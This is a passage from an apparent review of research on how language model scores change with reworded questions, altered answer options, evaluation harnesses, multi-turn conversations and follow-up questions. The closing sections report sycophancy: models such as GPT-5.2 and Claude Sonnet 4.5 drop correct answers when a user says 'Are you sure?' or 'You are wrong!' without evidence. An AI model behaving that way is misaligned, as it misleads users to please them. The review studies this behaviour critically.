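| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Most models did worse on questions with new names and numbers, mainly because of the new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. That may be true of some of the smaller models, but GPT-4o lost almost nothing, and the evidence is weak. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so even Gemma's loss of 7.9 points is only a little over two standard errors.

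Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the scores on the original questions as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that those scores are also estimates, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the losses are not statistically significant under the test these critics prefer. The critics have the stronger argument. The lower scores of most models on the new versions are only weak evidence of a real loss, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions, which may have been slightly easier.

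Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied among the 50 sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. That gap is normal for 50 sets with a standard deviation of about 3 points, as Gemma's had, since the best and worst would normally be about 13 points apart. A model with an independent 79% chance of success on every question would vary slightly more. The spread shows that Gemma solved some versions of a question and failed others, as expected of a model that gets a fifth of its questions wrong.

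The extra conditions made the questions harder. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Cutting the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Accuracy often fell faster with each added condition, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as a sign of pattern-matching. However, a condition can add more than one step to the calculation, and people also make more mistakes on longer problems.

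### Details that should not matter

The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

GPT-4o's loss of 32 points is too large to be ordinary noise, because its scores on these questions had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points across the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues then gave models eight worked versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant statement. This barely helped some models, but a few that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved a lot.

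Some of the added statements are ambiguous, though. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is the difference in purchase price, $60. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food and answered $39. A person might do the same, since people usually mention a plan in a question only if it matters. O1-preview's error on another question is harder to excuse. Asked what Liam should pay "now", given that prices were 10% lower last year, it calculated last year's bill, $261.90, instead of today's, $291.

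Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. A narrower explanation also fits. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on many of them may learn to use every number it finds. That is still a serious fault in an assistant, because people's requests often include details that don't matter.

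### Do newer models still rely on familiar answers?

Models from 2026 handle changed numbers well in at least one demanding field. Ran and colleagues, whose environmental-science problems were discussed under paraphrases, also wrote five versions with new numbers for each of 346 problems and recalculated the answers. No model setup scored significantly differently on these versions than on the originals, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Memorized textbook answers therefore explain little of the models' success, though the test could have missed a small advantage from familiarity. The models also avoided arithmetic slips by answering with programs.

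Models had more trouble when a changed condition ruled out the usual method. Even the strongest often failed by falling back on the standard solution, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. The €81 answer for nine tickets is a similar mistake, where the arithmetic is right but the rule no longer applies.

"Memorization" can therefore mean two things. A model may remember the answer to a particular question, in which case changing the numbers in the question will expose the problem. Or it may have learned a method so thoroughly that it applies the method where it doesn't belong. Changing the numbers won't reveal that, because the method still works. The evidence from 2026 points to the second problem much more than the first.

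A model can also be better at solving a problem than at understanding what the request requires. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's judgement without a measured failure rate, but it concerns one of the strongest models available.

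### When the right option disappears

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms in March and April 2025.

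The article's table and text disagree about which of three models suffered which loss. Both versions are below, in percentage points:

| Model | Loss according to the article's table | Loss according to its text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 | 38.2 |

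The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, fell the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, a net loss of only six correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, far too large a drop to be explained by chance. The published confidence intervals are less trustworthy because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests that they were calculated from 74 questions instead of 68.

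The altered questions require the model to reject every other option, where the originals only required it to recognize the best one. Someone who can rule out each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, will rule out all three only 73% of the time. This weakens Bedi and colleagues' argument that a model that truly reasoned would keep its score because the medicine has not changed. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how much harder it is for people.

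Models may also avoid the option "None of the other answers" because of its wording. It was correct in every altered question, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100%, and a model that tended to avoid it would have scored badly regardless of its medical knowledge. A simple control would be to replace a wrong option with the same phrase. If scores fell there too, the phrase would be at least part of the cause.

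Ran and colleagues found that newer models tend to rely on seeing the answer options, which could produce the same result. On 670 multiple-choice calculation problems about the atmosphere, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with the options and 60.0% when it had to compute the answer without them. GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% to 49.6%. Some of the answer keys were wrong, but after the researchers removed those questions and corrected for lucky guesses, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained across the models they tested.

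The replies helped explain the gap. Models often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option, sometimes noting that their own result was not on the list. A model that does this would do badly on the altered medical questions, where every specific option is wrong. Real patients don't come with a list of four options, so even the original MedQA scores probably overstated the models' ability.

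### The same puzzles in two setups

Scores can also change when the task stays the same but the software around the model changes. Developers call this software a harness. It determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in an adapted setup and 49.8% in the standard one.

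The two setups differ mainly in memory. Over a game's many moves, the software sends the model a series of requests. In the standard setup, only the notes the model writes down carry over from one request to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working from it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the previous version of the model. The headline scores were 62.7% for the standard setup and 99.9% for the adapted one, but they came from different levels of reasoning effort. With both at the maximum level, the adapted setup scored 98.6% and the standard score was still 62.7%. The adapted run also cost less, about $17,300 against $26,100, so extra spending does not explain its advantage. At lower effort levels, the standard score fell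 as low as 17.5%, while the adapted score never fell below 96.7%.

The two scores measure different things. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, uses the standard setup to compare models under identical conditions. The adapted setup shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every developer building on the model and weren't designed for the test. Two products built on the same model may therefore differ greatly in reliability if one of them discards the model's earlier reasoning.

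The games require a player to work out unfamiliar rules, so they are also evidence against the idea that models can only replay patterns from training. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed mechanics and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Someone booking a museum trip may leave out a condition without realizing it, so an assistant may need to ask about it, which no game in the test requires.

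### Telling memory, difficulty and noise apart

To find out why a model does worse on a near variant, testers first have to keep the setup fixed and run both versions several times. They should then compare the model's results on each question with its results on that question's variants. Small losses are hard to detect in overall averages alone because some questions are harder than others, and this comparison removes that effect.

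If the loss remains, testers should give the variant to people who can solve the original. If these people disagree about the answer, the variant is ambiguous and testers should drop it. The variant is harder than the original if people agree on the answer but make more mistakes. To check whether difficulty explains the model's failure, testers can add a new problem, as long and complex as the variant, that the usual method does solve. A model that solves this problem but fails the variant is probably applying the usual method where it doesn't work.

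Wrong answers also help show how the assistant failed, and a score that only marks them as wrong loses this information. If the customer asks about nine tickets and the assistant replies "€90", it has probably answered the old question. "€81" means it applied the discount without checking the condition, and "€107" looks like an arithmetic slip.

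## Why do results fall when a task is spread over several messages?

The tests described so far put the whole request into one message. In a conversation, people often start with a rough request and add the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks both in a single message and spread over several, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the details were spread out.

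Their paper first appeared in 2025 and won one of the two main awards at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the award committee discussed the age of the models but considered the conclusions still relevant. Experiments with newer models mostly support this, but researchers disagree about why the scores fall.

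### How the sharding experiment works

Laban and colleagues split complete instructions from public tests into pieces, which they called shards. They prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, choosing software commands (to play certain songs, for example), solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents.

One of the maths problems is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. A language model divided the problem into pieces and rewrote each one as something a user might say. The first piece always gives the aim, in this case "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The others give the rate, the target and the melting, and they have to make sense in any order. The answer is five hours, but anyone who answers before learning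 about the melting will say three.

To check that no information was lost, the researchers put all the pieces into one message and ran it ten times in the usual order and ten times shuffled. They discarded any instruction whose score fell below 80% of the original in either form. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining set by hand.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the full list of pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing the one that best fit the assistant's last reply. If the assistant asked how many snowballs Jay wanted, the simulated user could tell it. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a right answer or the pieces ran out. The assistant got credit for its best answer, so it had several chances to succeed instead of the single chance it had in the one-message version.

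The most important control puts all the rewritten pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. If the rewriting had removed or garbled some detail, scores on the list would fall as well. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
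| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 15 models kept 95% of their original score on average when given the list, and 61% in the conversations. Strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept 64.5% and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

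Splitting a task over several messages isn't enough on its own to lower results. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither model's results fell. An assistant can translate each pair of sentences and add it to what it already has, whereas in the snowball problem one new detail changes the whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

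A lower average can come from a loss of capability, a loss of reliability or both. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each form and looked at the spread of the scores. For each instruction, they define

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

and then average over the instructions. Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

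In their example, a model always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its average score and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. In conversations, its average falls to 60. If it now always solves six problems and never solves the other four, its aptitude has dropped to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of the same nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90 and its unreliability has risen to 90.

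When a task was spread over several messages, the models mostly became less reliable. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A good run scored about 50 points more than a bad run of the same instruction.

The modest loss of aptitude may hide a much larger drop in how often the model succeeds. When answers are marked only right or wrong, a problem that the model solves in two to eight of ten runs scores 100 for aptitude. A model could therefore go from solving a problem every time to solving it three times in ten without losing any aptitude. Like pass@k, aptitude measures how well the model does in its better runs, and a user who has only one conversation may not get one of those runs.

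GPT-4o's unreliability on 31 fairly complex instructions rose from 19 points when each was given in one message to 49 when it was split over only two. Making GPT-4o always pick the most likely token cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when instructions were complete, but in conversations about 30 points remained. This is because small differences in an early reply carry over into later ones.

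### How an early guess spoils the final answer

In one of the simulated conversations, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what Andrew baked. Instead of asking, the model makes up four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and starts estimating their calories.

The user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its invented list as a fifth kind and guesses 85 calories each. It does the same with 300 mini blueberry muffins, at 120 calories each. When the user explains that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one, the model adjusts its figures for the made-up croissant and mille-feuille.

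The model spends six messages filling in a list that began with invented pastries. The last two messages give the calories in a normal cinnamon roll (600) and a normal muffin (450), and the model correctly calculates 40,000 for the rolls and then 45,000 for the muffins. The right answer is the sum, 85,000, but the model never adds the two figures, and the conversation ends at 45,000.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably manage the addition. But early guesses were associated with poor results across the 15 models. In the programming and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some harder problems may also have opening messages that invite a hasty answer, so forcing a model to wait might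 raise scores by less than this difference. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the model wrote them over several messages, probably because parts of earlier attempts stayed in.

Reminders should fix the problem if the models are just losing track of details. Laban and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder on four of the tasks. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. In the other, the user said in a final message that the previous answers were wrong and listed every piece again.

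| How the details arrive | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a full recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Both kinds of reminder helped, but neither came close to restoring the original score. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower after a recap than with the one-message list alone, even though the recap contains everything in the list, so missing information can't explain the gap. The obvious difference is that the model's input still included the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers.

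### Are the assistant's own replies to blame?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, after repeating the main experiment with newer models. They ran 627 instructions from the same six tasks through five models and graded only the final reply. Spreading the instructions over several messages lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but didn't have the smallest drop.

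These are absolute falls, so they aren't comparable with the 39%. But GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its average loss over the six tasks was about 0.28 in the original experiment and 0.19 in the repetition. The studies sampled and graded replies differently, which could account for the difference, but the loss was substantial in both.

In their repetition, Li and colleagues cut off every reply at 1,000 tokens. This is a weakness because answers tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, so a short limit could lower results more in conversations than in single prompts. Laban and colleagues used the same limit for most models but allowed 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models, and report that replies seldom exceeded the limit. The limit is therefore unlikely to explain the original result, though it may have inflated some of the newer figures.

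For the causal test, Li and colleagues took finished conversations and replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write a new final reply. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027. Replacing the earlier replies therefore recovered only around a seventh of the average fall across the five models, which was about 0.186.

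As with paraphrases, many individual results changed even though the average changed little. In the tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit fixed 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of 1,329 successes to fail. It raised scores by 0.223 on software commands and lowered them by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because earlier replies about a program often contain useful draft code. It also made DeepSeek V3.2 worse overall. Replacing the replies with filler as long as the originals worked equally well, so the benefit didn't come just from shortening the conversation.

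Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone badly even though the model had done well with the complete instruction. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the result.

That figure exaggerates the influence of any single reply. Each conversation got about six tries, one for each earlier reply, and because every conversation had originally gone badly, a new try was more likely to help than hurt. If a plain rerun succeeded 10% of the time, six reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. Li and colleagues checked for this in 40 failures by Qwen3-14B, comparing each edit with a rerun that left the replies unchanged. Editing a reply still gained 0.085 more on average than rerunning alone. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference.

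So a model's earlier replies cause some of its later failures, but most of the average fall in results remained when those replies were removed. Either removing the replies also removed useful drafts along with the bad guesses, or the model has trouble combining details from separate messages even without its own replies among them.

### Separating the wording from the spreading

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, which gives them another way to fail. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split up 750 questions whose answers require facts from several documents. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods, plus a version without search. Answers earned partial credit for words they shared with the correct answer.

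The average score fell by 11.7%, or 5.1 points out of 100, when the system searched with all the user's messages so far. It fell by 16.3% when the system searched with only the latest message, and by 17% without any search. When the system searched with all the messages, unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

Here the one-message control gave a different result than in the original experiment. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewriting the question as a list of clues lowered scores by about 5.8 points. One clue was "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", which is natural to say but a poor search query. Spreading the clues over several messages then raised scores by about 0.6 points. An old-fashioned keyword search lost 11.7 points from the rewriting alone and regained 5.2 in the conversations, where it ran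 a new search after every message and had more chances to find the right document.

Spreading the clues over several messages lowered scores by 11.6 points even when the search had found all the necessary documents in both versions, so the models must have had trouble combining facts that arrived at different times. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both versions but lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

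The choice of baseline matters for voice assistants too. In *SCB* (2026), a test of spoken conversations, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when it received the instructions one piece at a time. That was better than its 70.0% on the original instructions but worse than its 81.6% with all the pieces at once. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that works directly with audio fell sharply on both comparisons, from 85.0% on the original instructions and 80.0% with all the pieces at once to 55.0% with one piece at a time.

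### Is the test fair to the assistant?

The first message alone doesn't contain enough information to answer the snowball question, so a person might guess wrong too. But a wrong first guess doesn't lower the score, because the assistant needs only one right answer, and by the last message it has every detail. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say how many mistakes people would make. Still, a person who noted each detail and waited for the last message could then answer much as if all the details had come as a list in one message.

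The assistant could also have asked for the missing details. The simulated user would answer, but it gave at most one detail per message, so an assistant that asked three questions at once got one answer. Instead, the models usually attempted a database query or a software command right after the first message.

The models had not been told that more details were coming, so Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification. This made little difference to GPT-4o's average score, which rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose by nearly 7 points in programming and fell by 6 on software commands.

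### Does the assistant misread what the user wants?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand the request. They consider an early guess reasonable, because training rewards helpful answers over endless questions. But the simulated user rarely says when a guess is wrong. It just adds the next detail, which the model treats as approval. A real person would probably object if they asked about Andrew's baking and got a response about a raspberry mille-feuille.

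Liu and colleagues write the chance of a reply as a sum over everything the user might want:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here R is the reply, C is the conversation so far and I is a possible intention. P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to that intention given the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability of the reply given that intention. A model that solves the problem when it is stated in full has a high P(R | I) for the right reply and intention. On this account, it fails in conversation because it assigns too much probability to the wrong intention.

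To test this, Liu and colleagues added a "mediator", a separate language-model step that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. The mediator followed rules that another language model had derived from a few examples of failed conversations and the matching complete instructions. They also put the details in a logical order, in case an odd order had confused the models.

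GPT-5.2's average score over four tasks fell from about 91 with complete instructions to 48.5 in conversations. (The article gives 92.7 for complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.) Presenting the information in a logical order didn't prevent the drop. The mediator raised the average to 72.6, recovering a little over half of the loss, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning made similar gains of about 20 to 24 points. A memory tool that only retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 3 points, while the mediator raised it by 20.

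This is good evidence that models often work on the wrong version of the problem. Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks information that the user has left out. Their own experiment counts against this, because the mediator works from the same conversation, so the details in its complete request must have been there already. One of the mediator's rules is to collect facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, which is close to what Li and colleagues did with "Acknowledged". *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training closed 75–100% of the gap on the maths task.

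There is also evidence that misreading isn't the whole explanation. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which the user replaces or withdraws earlier requests. The eight models they tested solved fewer tasks this way than when they received the final request in one message. Giving the models a correct account of what the user finally wanted helped, but didn't restore their single-message scores.

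### Would real users see the same fall?

Laban and colleagues checked a sample of their conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid, so outright mistakes by the simulated user explain little of the drop in results. But the simulated user is not very lifelike, because it always states its aim first, reveals the details in neat pieces and never gives up. The researchers suspect that real conversations are messier and that their results understate the problem.

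Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained a model on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side instead of the assistant's. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on programming and maths tasks when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but 57.4% when the trained model, which phrased its requests less directly, played the user. The trained model was small, with 8 billion parameters, so part of the drop could have occurred because it described some details badly.

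Even good simulated users differ noticeably from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. On an index of how closely behaviour and judgements matched those of real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while the people scored 92.7.

In another respect, the experiment probably makes conversations look worse than they are, because it covers only tasks that the user builds up piece by piece. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of users' later messages in real chat logs made sense on their own. When people change the subject or ask something new, an early mistake does little harm. The 39% fall is therefore a poor estimate for long chats in general.

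The logs do contain the same kind of error, though. One user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new version, where it caused a bug. Without its earlier reply in the conversation, the model wrote the code correctly.

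## What happens when the user asks a follow-up question or doubts the answer?

People often respond to an answer with a question that builds on it or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Their first request was already complete, unlike the tasks that users revealed piece by piece.

### Follow-up questions from real patients

*THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) contains 2,437 threads from 2015 to 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. In each thread, the patient asked at least two follow-up questions and a professional answered every question. Five models answered 948 questions from 238 of the threads. Each model received the patient's messages one at a time, with its own earlier answers still in the conversation.

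GPT-4o graded every answer against the professional's. Full marks required the same core explanation, next steps, warnings and degree of urgency, with no false statements. An answer got half marks if it was useful but left out an important warning, for example, and nothing if it was wrong or missed the question. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | First question | Second question | Third question | Third question, with the professional's earlier answers |
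|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

All five models did worse on the third question than on the first, and the scores of the two best models fell the most. Scores didn't keep falling after that. GPT-5, for example, averaged 61.4 on the fourth to sixth questions. Most of its lost marks were for incomplete answers, since it got only 11.3% of all the questions completely wrong. But in 16.8% of GPT-5's conversations and 27.7% of Claude Haiku's, at least one answer got full marks and at least one got none.

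### Are later questions simply harder?

The last column of the table comes from a control experiment in which Munnangi and Savage replaced each model's earlier answers with the professional's and had the model answer again. If a model's earlier mistakes had caused its later ones, its score should have recovered. Claude Haiku improved slightly, but GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did worse.

The patients wrote their follow-ups in reply to the professional, so the questions may not fit the model's answers. Asking which of two tests to have first, for example, makes no sense if the model never recommended any tests. The control avoids this mismatch by using the professional's answers in the conversation, but the scores stayed low.

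Munnangi and Savage conclude that later questions are harder, and they attribute 156% of GPT-5's fall in score to difficulty. A share above 100% suggests a problem with the calculation. It divides the 25.2-point gap between GPT-5's first score and its third score in the control by the ordinary fall of 16.2 points, so anything else that lowers later scores also counts as difficulty.

The grading could be one such factor. The grader's prompt includes the question and both answers but not the earlier conversation, so the grader may be unable to identify what "it" refers to in "Should I stop taking it?" Another could be the brevity of the professionals' answers, which averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5. A model that copied this brevity might leave out warnings the grader checks for.

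The experiment makes it unlikely that the models' own earlier answers caused most of the fall, but it doesn't measure difficulty directly. To measure it, researchers could rewrite each third question as a complete message and give it to the models in a new conversation. If the scores stayed low, that would indicate that the third questions are harder in themselves.

Difficulty could also explain why errors came in clusters. GPT-5 got a question completely wrong 38.6% of the time after a completely wrong answer, but only 6.3% of the time after a fully correct one. A similar gap can appear even when no error causes another. Suppose a model gets half of the questions wrong in one thread out of ten, because the illness is obscure, and 5% wrong in the other nine, with every answer within each thread independent of the last. It would be wrong about 29% of the time after a wrong answer and 7% of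 the time after a right one.

### The same question at different points in a conversation

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, avoided the problem of difficulty by asking the same questions at different points. They showed seven models six charts and screenshots early in a conversation and then added unrelated chat. At four points they saved the conversation and asked 200 questions about the material, using a fresh copy each time so that no question could affect another. Half of the questions had no answer in the material. For the other half, the model had to give both the right answer and the right source. The table shows how often some of the models did so, in per cent:

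| Model | After 23,000 tokens | After 50,000 | After 80,000 | After 100,000, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.0 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 34.4 |

GPT-5 barely changed. At the third point, it correctly answered 94.0% of the questions it had got right at the first, compared with 73.9% for Claude Haiku. The smallest model in the table had lost almost all its accuracy by 80,000 tokens but partly recovered after the software condensed the conversation.

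The medical conversations were much shorter. Based on average question and answer lengths, GPT-5 would have reached the third question after roughly 1,500 tokens, so length alone is a poor explanation for its 16-point fall there. But looking up a value in a chart is simpler than applying earlier medical advice to a new worry, so GPT-5 could pass the chart test and still have trouble with the medical one.

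One of GPT-5's faults was also stable. At every point, the model treated 19% to 25% of the unanswerable questions as answerable.

### Which skills fail first?

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested eleven conversational skills, including keeping to a format, recovering from errors and following revised instructions. The 363 tasks ranged in depth from zero to six, with deeper tasks taking more turns. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each attempted every task five times. Saban then grouped the tasks by which models had passed or failed them.

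The largest group contained 162 tasks, mostly at depth six, and all five models failed them whatever the skill. All five passed a group of 42 tasks at depth zero. The 162 tasks are 45% of the collection, but Saban chose tasks by searching for the depth at which models start to fail, so 45% isn't a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

Differences between skills appeared mainly at depths two and three. In a group of 21 tasks, mostly about recovering from errors and staying in a role, GPT-5.4 failed 77% of the time and the other models always failed. In another group of ten tasks, mostly about revised instructions and references to much earlier messages, DeepSeek never failed and the others failed 88% to 97% of the time.

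These differences are weak evidence about any particular model. Sorting tasks by which models passed them will produce groups in which models differ, even if some of the differences are luck. For another group, of 11 tasks, the published confidence intervals for the failure rate overlap: 40.0% to 91.5% for Claude Sonnet and 74.1% to 100% for the other models. Saban nevertheless argues that Sonnet's lower failure rate is real because the intervals don't overlap. The general failure at depth six is much clearer than any ranking by skill.

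### The FlipFlop experiment

Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured one form of it in the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged each answer without giving any evidence against it.

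When challenged, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The drop varied widely with the wording of the challenge. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Mentioning a teacher who had called the answer wrong lowered it about as much as the second wording.

Accuracy fell even though every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4's accuracy fell because 88.4% of its initial answers were right, which left few wrong ones to correct. It changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would therefore abandon about nine right ones and change only three or four wrong ones, some of them to another wrong answer.

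### Do newer assistants still give way?

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
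|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers after the mild question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its right answers after the flat contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro held up well against both. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 did worse after the mild question than after the flat contradiction. The researchers labelled each model's second answer either right or wrong, even if it hedged, which may have affected the count.

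The test also didn't control for ordinary variation, so Claude Sonnet's nine losses and ten gains after "Are you sure?" could have come simply from answering the same questions again.

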